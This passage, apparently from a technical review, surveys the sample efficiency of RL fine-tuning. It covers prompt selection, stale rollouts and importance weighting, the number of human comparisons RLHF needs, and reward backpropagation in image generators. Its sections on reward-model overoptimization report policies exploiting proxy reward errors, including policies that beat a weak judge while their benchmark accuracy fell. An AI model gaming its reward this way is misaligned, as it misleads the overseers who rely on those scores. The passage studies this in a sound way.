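In one experiment, they tested the coin-flip case by replacing the rewards for half of the training problems with random ones and training Qwen3-8B-Base for 100 steps.

| Selection method | Share of corrupted problems chosen, start to end | Average of AMC and AIME scores |
|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 18% to 30% | 44.4% |
| Random | 50% | 37.2% |
| Success rate closest to 0.5 | 82% to 87% | 15.2% |

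This is a harsh test for difficulty filters, since real grading errors are rarely random. But it shows that success rates alone can't distinguish a useful problem from a badly graded one.

In the standard setting, GradAlign generates about 85,000 rollouts to select problems, 16 for each of 5,120 candidates and up to 200 validation problems. It then trains on 1,280 problems with 128 rollouts each, or about 164,000, so it needs 52% more rollouts than random selection for the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues report about 65% more computation. When trained on a large collection of problems from the web, GradAlign averaged 47.1% on held-out tests, against 45.0% for random selection. Training longer with random selection might not have closed this gap, at least in mathematics, where accuracy under random selection started to fall after step 120.

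In another test, the target was the Countdown number puzzle, which made up 12% of the training pool. After 50 steps, GradAlign reached 34.0% and random selection reached 10.4%. GradAlign kept 5% of candidates, so if it trained on each chosen problem once, selection took about 2.5 times as many rollouts as training. Anyone who knew the target could have picked out the Countdown problems by hand.

The gradient estimates are noisy as well. When Yang and colleagues computed the alignment scores twice with 32 rollouts per problem, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.30. With 512 rollouts, the correlation was 0.79. The ranking of individual problems must be quite unreliable with the standard 16 rollouts. The coin-flip test used 64 rollouts for estimation, which was evidently enough to avoid many corrupted problems.

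### Hard prompts in small models

Difficulty filters usually remove easy and hard prompts together. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) removed only the hard ones. They used GRPO to train three small Qwen2.5 models on problems from MATH, which labels difficulty from level 1 to level 5. They trained one version of each model on all five levels and another on only levels 1 to 3. The second version trained for about 45% as many steps as the first.

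| Model | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model even scored higher on level 5 problems when it trained without any (14.9%) than when it trained with them (12.5%). A shorter run doesn't explain this, since training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set, gave worse results than training on the full dataset.

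Yadav and colleagues attribute the harm to rare successes that produce noisy gradients. That fits how GRPO computes advantages, since a lone success in a group of 8 gets an advantage of 2.65. They also describe a "capacity boundary" that small models can't cross, but their evidence doesn't establish one. The larger models often ran out of tokens on level 5 problems before giving an answer, and more rollouts per prompt or a higher token limit might have helped. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

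A fixed label such as "level 5" also doesn't reflect what the policy has learned. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 at the start of training may have a rate of 0.3 later, so removing it permanently could waste a useful problem.

### Training on a single prompt

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also improved substantially, and PPO worked as well as GRPO.

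Training on one problem saved only prompts. The program copied the problem 128 times to fill each batch and generated 8 responses to each copy, so every step used 1,024 rollouts, as many as with the larger dataset. Two thousand steps used about 2 million rollouts. Test accuracy with the best single problem was still rising between steps 500 and 2,000, while the run on 1,209 problems hardly improved after step 1,000. One-example training may well be less efficient per rollout than training on the larger dataset.

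The problem was also unlikely to teach the model much mathematics. One of the successful examples asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts. The dataset's reference answer was 12.8, so the verifier rewarded a less accurate answer, but the model's general accuracy still improved.

Wang and colleagues provide much of the evidence for a more modest explanation. They trained the same model with no reward, using only a term that makes its outputs more varied, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the gain from one-example training. For some examples, most of the improvement may have come from teaching the model the expected answer format, which accounted for a similarly large part of the gain from the full dataset. Other examples, including the wind problem, improved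 accuracy beyond what format explained, and removing parts of the training objective showed that the policy gradient was the main cause.

Most likely, the model could already solve these problems, and many rollouts on almost any prompt were enough to make it do so reliably. The few examples that failed support this explanation, because the model rarely earned a reward on them. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects works better. Neither result implies that one prompt can teach a skill the model lacks.

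### Why old rollouts cause trouble

Once the policy has changed, its old rollouts come from the wrong distribution. Suppose a policy answers "yes" with probability $p$ and earns 1 for "yes" and 0 otherwise. If it produced its rollouts at $p=0.2$ and has since moved to $p=0.5$, the true slope is now $p(1-p)=0.25$. Each "yes" gives an estimate of $1-p=0.5$, but only a fifth of the old rollouts are "yes", so the average estimate is 0.1.

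An importance weight corrects this by multiplying each rollout's contribution by its new probability divided by its old one. For "yes" that is $0.5/0.2=2.5$, which raises the estimate to 1.25 and the average to the correct 0.25. The correction also adds noise, because the estimate depends on fewer rollouts with larger weights. The variance per rollout is 0.25, four times that of fresh rollouts.

The exact weight for a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. For a 1,000-token response, the product is about 21,000 if each token has become 1% more likely, and about 0.00004 if each has become 1% less likely. With these weights, a handful of rollouts would dominate every update, so PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio alone.

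This shortcut introduces a bias that grows with staleness. Suppose that since a two-token response was sampled, training has made the first token 10,000 times less likely but hasn't changed the probability of the second given the first. The exact weight for the second token's gradient is 0.0001, because the policy would now almost never reach that point, but GRPO uses a weight of 1.

Even fresh rollouts can be slightly off-policy, because the generating and training programs compute different probabilities for the same token. If the differences are random and about 1% per token, the exact importance weight for a 10,000-token response is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. A consistent difference of only 0.1% would make it wrong by a factor of about 22,000. Most of this error doesn't show up in token-level ratios, but a few tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between the two programs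 can still destabilise training.

Besides capping the ratio between the two programs, developers can run both in FP16, a 16-bit number format with steps eight times finer than those of the more common BF16. FP16 covers a narrower range, so very large or very small numbers need more care.

### Rollouts that are a thousand updates old

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how much staleness GRPO can tolerate. They define $\mu$ as the number of updates per round of generation. With $\mu=4$, the program generates enough rollouts for 4 updates, makes those updates, and generates again. With $\mu=1{,}024$, it generates rollouts only four times in a run of 4,096 updates, and the last rollouts in each round are 1,023 updates old when the optimiser uses them.

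Every run used 32 prompts per update and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of about 1.05 million rollouts. The program used each rollout once, so it could only save time. Switching less often between generation and training reduces copying of the parameters back and forth and frees memory for generating more responses at once.

Their method, μ-GRPO, is based on a study of how training on stale rollouts fails. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, so many tokens fell outside the limits that learning levelled off early. Widening the limits to 0 and 5 restored fast learning at first, but then accuracy collapsed. Before each collapse, some tokens in below-average responses had become less than one ten-thousandth as likely as when the policy generated them.

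Removing only those tokens from the update did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. The later tokens have ordinary ratios but follow text that the policy would no longer generate, as in the two-token example. μ-GRPO therefore keeps the wide limits and drops an entire below-average response if any of its tokens crosses the threshold. This removed 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average, depending on the model.

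The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the total training time in hours. M2PO is an earlier method for stale rollouts that masks tokens to limit the variance of the ratios.

| Model | GRPO, $\mu=4$ | GRPO, $\mu=1{,}024$ | M2PO, $\mu=1{,}024$ | μ-GRPO, $\mu=1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 21.4%, 21.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
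| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 46.8%, 20.2 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 28.1%, 24.2 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 50.1%, 49.7 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 67.8%, 68.3 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

Ordinary GRPO scored between 4 and 9 points lower with stale rollouts, and μ-GRPO recovered most or all of that loss. On average, μ-GRPO trained 1.53 times as fast as GRPO with fresh rollouts. The largest speed-up, 2.2 times, was for Qwen3-Base-8B, the only model that lost accuracy. The average speed-up for the other four models was 1.35 times. Tian and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of every run using the same tests on which they reported results, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

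In a programming test, GRPO and μ-GRPO reached 39.3% and 38.6%, and training time fell from 98.9 hours to 45.7.

Another of their experiments does bear on the number of rollouts, and it found that more updates on smaller batches gave higher accuracy from the same rollouts. They generated one set of about 322,000 rollouts and made one pass over it with each batch size. Batches of 256 prompts allowed 157 updates and gave an accuracy of 41.9%. Batches of 32 allowed 1,259 updates and gave 44.2%, even though the later updates used much staler data.

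Some fresh data still helped. With the total fixed at 4,096 updates, generating rollouts in four rounds gave 48.0%, compared with 45.7% when they were all generated at the start.

### Other ratios and clipping rules

Several other methods change the ratio or the clipping rule. GSPO, introduced in 2025, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response, and takes a root so that its size doesn't depend on length:

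$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It changes little, so GSPO sets its clipping limits within a few ten-thousandths of 1. If one token in a 1,000-token response becomes 10,000 times less likely and the others stay the same, $s$ falls to 0.991. This is outside the limits, so GSPO would drop the response if its advantage were negative, much as μ-GRPO does. Because of the root, $s$ is also no longer the exact importance weight, so the bias remains in another form.

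DAPO's clip-higher rule raises only the upper limit on the ratio, from 1.2 to 1.28, because that limit restricts increases in probability most for unlikely tokens. *DAPO* found that the policy's outputs became nearly identical under the old limit and stayed more varied under the new one. Adding the rule raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%.

CISPO, which the company MiniMax introduced in 2025, caps the importance weight without removing the token from the update. The gradient for a token is

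$$\min(\rho_t,c)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the cap and the optimiser treats the capped weight as a constant. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.5 and the cap is 1.3, PPO with a limit of 1.2 gives it no gradient, while CISPO gives it a weight of 1.3. Rare words that start a useful line of reasoning can therefore keep contributing. Like PPO, CISPO looks at each token separately, so it doesn't correct for text that the policy would no longer write.

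### Replay buffers and asynchronous training

A replay buffer stores old rollouts so that the program can train on them several times. If half of every batch comes from the buffer, the policy generates half as many new rollouts per update. The program also has to store each token's probability under the policy that generated it, since the importance weights depend on that probability.

Asynchronous training also uses stale rollouts, but does so to reduce idle time. One set of processors generates rollouts continuously while another updates the policy, so neither has to wait for the longest response in a batch. When Tian and colleagues ran GRPO this way with a maximum lag of 4 updates, the training processors still waited 24.2% of the time. With μ-GRPO and a maximum lag of 1,024 updates, they waited 0.6% of the time. Training took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3, and accuracy was about the same,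 at 47.7% and 47.9%.

Agents that learned Atari games in the 2010s coped with far older data. DeepMind's DQN sampled its training data from the last million frames of play. This worked partly because DQN learns the value of each action from an equation that holds for experience from any policy, so it doesn't need the importance weights that a policy gradient does. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, which used the policy gradient method PPO, learned more slowly from older data.

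Other explanations are conjecture. A language model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, compared with at most 18 actions for an Atari agent, so the probability of any one token can fall much further. A language model also starts with abilities that a bad update can destroy, which a game-playing agent usually lacks. μ-GRPO's results suggest that the difference is smaller than people assumed, at least when the learning rate is low.

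Staleness measured in updates is therefore hard to compare between runs with different learning rates. Tian and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001. With a rate 15 times higher, fewer than 70 updates could move the parameters about as far as 1,024 did in their runs.

### Larger steps on fresh rollouts

The other way to get more from each rollout is to use fresh rollouts and take larger update steps. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) compared two settings for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. The standard setting used 1,152 responses per update, or 115,200 over 100 updates. The aggressive setting used 96 responses per update, or 9,600 over 100 updates, and a learning rate five times higher.

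GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE learned faster per response with the aggressive setting, but their accuracy then collapsed below the starting model's. Clipping could not have prevented this, since every ratio is 1 when the optimiser takes a single step on fresh rollouts.

Their method, CAPO, tries to predict which tokens would cause a damaging update. For each token, it works out the parameter change $\Delta$ that an optimiser step on that token alone would make, then estimates two quantities:

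$$m_H=g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta,\qquad m_F=\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$$

The first quantity is the predicted change in expected reward, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy before and after the step, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. These matrices would be far too large for the whole network, so CAPO considers only the last layer and never writes out the full matrices. It masks the tokens for which either quantity is too large.

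CAPO masked at most about 8% of tokens early in training and under 2% later, and added less than 3% to the time per step. It remained stable in the aggressive setting across five seeds. Compared with GRPO in the standard setting, it needed 30 times fewer responses on MATH and 9 times fewer on an average of eight tests. A run took about 4 hours instead of a day, roughly a sixfold reduction.

The factor of 30 combines the effects of CAPO, a smaller batch, and a higher learning rate. Melo and colleagues tuned CAPO's thresholds by hand but tested GRPO only at two extreme settings, a cautious one and an aggressive one that collapsed. Using GRPO with a batch of 96 and a moderate learning rate, or stopping the aggressive run before it collapsed, might have achieved much of the gain. CAPO's clearest contribution is preventing the collapse, which it also did when they added it to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE.

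They also tried taking 2 or 5 steps on each batch with GRPO. The usual clipping limit of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Tighter limits prevented it but lowered accuracy, more so with 5 steps than with 2.

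## Experiments on saving human judgements

Choosing prompts and reusing rollouts save compute, but not the time of the people whose comparisons train the reward model. Early projects varied widely in how many comparisons they collected. OpenAI trained summarisation models on about 60,000 comparisons in 2019 and about 65,000 in 2020. For InstructGPT in 2022, people ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, though pairs from the same ranking aren't independent. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

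### From comparisons to scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another equal the difference between their scores. Suppose people choose A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B over C in 6 of 10. The best-fitting score differences are $\log(8/2)=1.39$ between A and B and $\log(6/4)=0.41$ between B and C. A therefore scores 1.79 above C, and the model predicts that people would choose A over C 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

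A real dataset usually has one judgement per pair, so the network has to generalise from features that responses share. For each comparison, training minimises $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. The size of this loss's slope is $1-\sigma(d)$. If the network wrongly scores the chosen response 1 point lower than the rejected one, the slope is 0.73. If it scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the slope is 0.05 and the comparison barely changes the network.

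Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$, so the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

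DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Liu and colleagues show in their survey that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in features, where $p$ is the probability that a person prefers the first response. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.05 when $p=0.95$. But comparing two nearly identical responses gives little information even when $p=0.5$, because their features hardly differ.

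The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project that trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small extra networks on top, each of which estimates the probability that one response beats the other. The program requests a judgement on the pair whose estimates have the highest variance. If all 100 networks put the probability at 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. If half of them give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a judgement would show which half is wrong. In one example, where the task was to classify a comment's sentiment, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

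A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, supplied all the judgements. Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of using them:

| Method | Which policy writes the compared responses | Which pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, retrained every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | The current policy, updated every 64 comparisons | Random |
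| Information-directed | The current policy, updated every 64 comparisons | Highest variance |

The information-directed method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. It updated the policy with a form of REINFORCE whose reward was the predicted probability of winning minus one half. Earlier online methods had collapsed partway through training, and adding a small positive constant to the reward prevented the collapse.

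The tenfold saving comes from the information-directed method as a whole, not only from how it chooses pairs, since online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training. The method didn't require more responses in total. It generates about 32 per comparison, or 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons, while the offline method generates about 4, or 800,000 for 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with 1 million comparisons achieving the same result as 1 billion. This projection is speculative because it extends fitted curves to 5,000 times the size of the largest offline dataset they used.

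*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with an online version of DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection gave almost no improvement in win rate over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs.

The two studies used nearly opposite rules. Oh and colleagues' rule picks the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The model predicts the outcomes of those pairs with the most certainty, so $p(1-p)$ is small. Their result is good evidence against that rule, but little evidence for or against choosing pairs on which the reward estimates disagree.

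### Where rollouts stop replacing judgements

More rollouts let the policy fit the reward model more closely, including its mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Two are common, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and measured rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has only a 2% chance of appearing and a true quality of 0.4, but its measured reward is 0.64. Applying the formula for the ideal policy at several strengths of the KL penalty gives:

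| KL penalty $\beta$ | Probability of the third response | Measured reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

The measured reward rises throughout, while true quality peaks and then falls below its starting value. These values are for exact optima, so sampling more rollouts would only bring the policy closer to them.

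Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimised policies against the proxies. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

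$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants ($\beta$ is not the KL penalty here). With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for instance, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses, and returns to zero at $d=4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

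More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help. In these experiments a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

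DPO has the same problem even though it omits the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Quality doesn't have to rise and then fall, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still ranks all responses correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour responses that optimisation makes common.

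### Fresh comparisons

As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike those that people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. New comparisons of the current policy's responses reduce this extrapolation. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. The second round would add $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant between rounds and that the distances add up.

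In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and mostly 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The gains shrank, and for most methods they became small after the third round. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth round's stayed positive.

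Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Pooling gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which would help even if the comparisons were stale. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first round's, so fresh comparisons help even without more data. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was safer than continuing from the previous policy, which often couldn't recover once it had exploited an earlier reward model.

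### How many comparisons theory requires

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches when there are $n$ comparisons. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features, and that the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. They also assume exact optimisation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best KL-penalised policy is

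$$\text{reward model: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons with a reward model and twice as many with DPO. If $\beta=0.1$ and both feature lists have 4,096 entries (the width of the final layer in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model), the two bounds are equal at about 410,000 comparisons, and the reward model's is smaller below that. Asghari and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since the methods they tried without a reward model did worse with up to 200,000 comparisons.

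The KL penalty makes the faster rate possible. Without a penalty, ranking two responses wrongly loses the whole difference in reward between them. With one, the ideal policy shifts smoothly as the reward changes, and near the optimum a reward error of size $e$ causes a loss of only about $e^2/\beta$. Since $e$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the loss shrinks as $1/n$. This argument also applies to a policy that exactly optimises a fitted reward model, so the faster rate is not necessarily specific to DPO.

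The penalised optimum is worse than the unpenalised one by up to $\beta$ times the divergence between the best policy and the reference model. Reducing $\beta$ as data accumulates shrinks this difference but returns DPO's rate to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, reward modelling has a fixed error that more comparisons can't remove, whereas DPO can reduce its extra error by lowering $\beta$.

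All of these bounds also grow if the comparisons leave some combinations of features untested. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can then fail, while one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the responses of a good policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the opposite assumption about generalisation. Each response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $s$, so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

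$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a given response suits the prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ Gaussian draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. With $q=1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises this limit by only about 11% when $K$ is large. The bound also implies that developers should let the policy move further from its starting point as they collect more comparisons, with $K$ growing like $\log M$.

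They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter judge and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Instead of training a policy, they used best-of-$n$ selection and reweighted sampled responses. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse, explaining 80.3%. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and part of the measured gain must come from seeing more prompts.

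The bound applies only to methods that choose pairs without any information about their rewards. Asghari and colleagues' method uses earlier answers to choose later pairs, so it could do better than the bound.

### What simulated judges can show

Models supplied the judgements in all of these recent experiments, largely because measuring a curve with human judges would take too many labels. A simulated judge can score every response, and researchers can control its errors. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the growth with $M$ kept roughly the same shape. Experiments with simulated judges are well suited to comparing methods under identical conditions.

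These experiments are weaker evidence about how many judgements real people would have to give. Asghari and colleagues' simulator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with a single score per response, the same assumption their reward model makes. But real people disagree with each other. If half of them prefer a short answer by 2 points and the other half prefer a long one by 2 points, the fitted difference is zero, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise.

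The same simulator measured the final win rates, so a policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would appear to have improved. Oh and colleagues saw this problem with a small, weak judge. Some policies won more than 90% of the judge's comparisons against the starting model while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

Human judges may also choose an answer that only looks correct, so their labels can differ from what people want. A gold model leaves out this weakness by construction, and Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. Detecting such errors would require checking the final responses more carefully than the original annotators did, for example by giving experts time to verify each claim.

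## Experiments with image generators, where the reward can be differentiated

The experiments so far used only the value of the reward. With image generators, researchers can also differentiate the reward, so they can train the same model on the same reward using either a policy gradient or the gradient of the reward itself.

Most image generators are diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. To train a flow model, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. A network $v_\theta$ sees the mixture and a text prompt, and learns to predict $\epsilon-x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly steps the other way:

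$$x_{i-1}=x_i-h_i\,v_\theta(x_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the size of the step, for instance 1/25 with 25 equal steps. Diffusion models also work backwards from noise in this way. Each step varies smoothly with $\theta$, so if the reward is a neural network, software can backpropagate from the score through the final image and the whole chain of steps. Papers on image generation call this the direct-gradient approach.

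Policy gradient methods need the probability of each action, so they add a little Gaussian noise at every generation step, which makes each step a random action with a known log-probability. They then have to estimate from a single reward how the noise at every step and in every part of the image affected the result.

### DRaFT and DDPO

The first comparison came from Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their method, DRaFT, backpropagates the reward through the sampling steps into a LoRA adapter. They compared it with DDPO, which applies REINFORCE to the noisy sampling steps and adds PPO-style clipping. They used both methods to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The reward came from a network that rates the aesthetic quality of images from 1 to 10.

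DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Clark and colleagues report that their method, DRaFT, maximised the score more than 200 times faster. If this speedup is measured in reward queries, DRaFT matched DDPO with fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates at its batch size of 4. DDPO's developers reran their experiment and supplied the results used here because their published run had a bug in the reward.

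The theory predicts a large gap when the output has thousands of coordinates and the reward is smooth. But the experiment covered one small set of prompts, and it measured success by the same score that training maximised. With more training, the images became very similar while still scoring highly. DRaFT's basic objective does not discourage this, since it has no KL penalty and variety does not raise the average reward.

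### Why one step beat fifty

Clark and colleagues also varied how many of the 50 sampling steps they differentiated through. Each run had 10,000 updates, and the reward was HPSv2, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

| Steps differentiated | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
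| Last 1 | 0.347 |
| Last 1, with extra noise samples (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |

Differentiating more steps made each update slower, and beyond about five it also made the updates less useful. Exploding gradients appear to be the main reason for the less useful updates, since gradient size grew with the number of steps. Limiting gradient size more tightly helped the 50-step version a lot but didn't close the gap, while the one-step version worked equally well at every limit tested.

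The one-step gradient leaves out most of the true gradient. It was almost at right angles to the gradients through more than 30 steps, so following it would change the model in a nearly unrelated way. Training with it still worked because the same network runs at every step, so what the adapter learns at the last step also changes the earlier ones. When Clark and colleagues switched the adapter on for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. The adapter had to run for at least 10 to 20 steps to have a substantial effect.

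DRaFT-LV reduces the variance of the one-step gradient. It makes two separately noised copies of the finished image, repeats the last denoising step on each, and adds up the gradients. It learned about twice as fast as the one-step method with roughly 10% more computation. It was also about twice as fast as ReFL, an earlier direct-gradient method that stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in a single step, and scores that prediction.

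### Shorter paths to the early steps

Early sampling steps largely determine an image's layout, so later methods try to get the reward gradient to those steps without differentiating the whole chain. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the two usual problems with differentiating a long chain. Backpropagating through every step takes too much memory for a large model, and the gradient can explode.

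A two-step chain shows which parts of the gradient the shortcuts leave out. Let the image be a single number, let the network output $v_\theta(x)=\theta x$ with $\theta=1$, and take two steps of size 0.5 starting from $x_2=1$. The chain goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the slope of the final number with respect to $\theta$ is $-0.5$. This is the sum of a direct effect of $-0.5$ at the first step, a direct effect of $-0.25$ at the second, and an indirect effect of $+0.25$, which arises because changing the first step changes the network's input at the second. Differentiating only the last step gives $-0.25$, and differentiating both steps with the network's inputs held fixed gives $-0.75$. In a long chain, the indirect effects contain products of many Jacobians, so leaving them out keeps the gradient from exploding but introduces some bias.

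*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates the image normally and then picks two random points along the way. For the backward pass, it replaces the chain of steps with two long leaps, one from the first point to the second and one from the second point to the image. It keeps the first leap's indirect effect on the second but multiplies it by 0.3. Memory use is constant, and any step can receive a gradient. However, a long leap may land far from where the real chain went. In one of Wang and colleagues' LeapAlign runs, the reward collapsed when this mismatch became very large.

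Their own framework, FlowBP, stores the states and velocities from an ordinary sampling run and recomputes only a few of the steps with gradients. In its simplest version, FlowBP-Sparse, the gradient of the final image is

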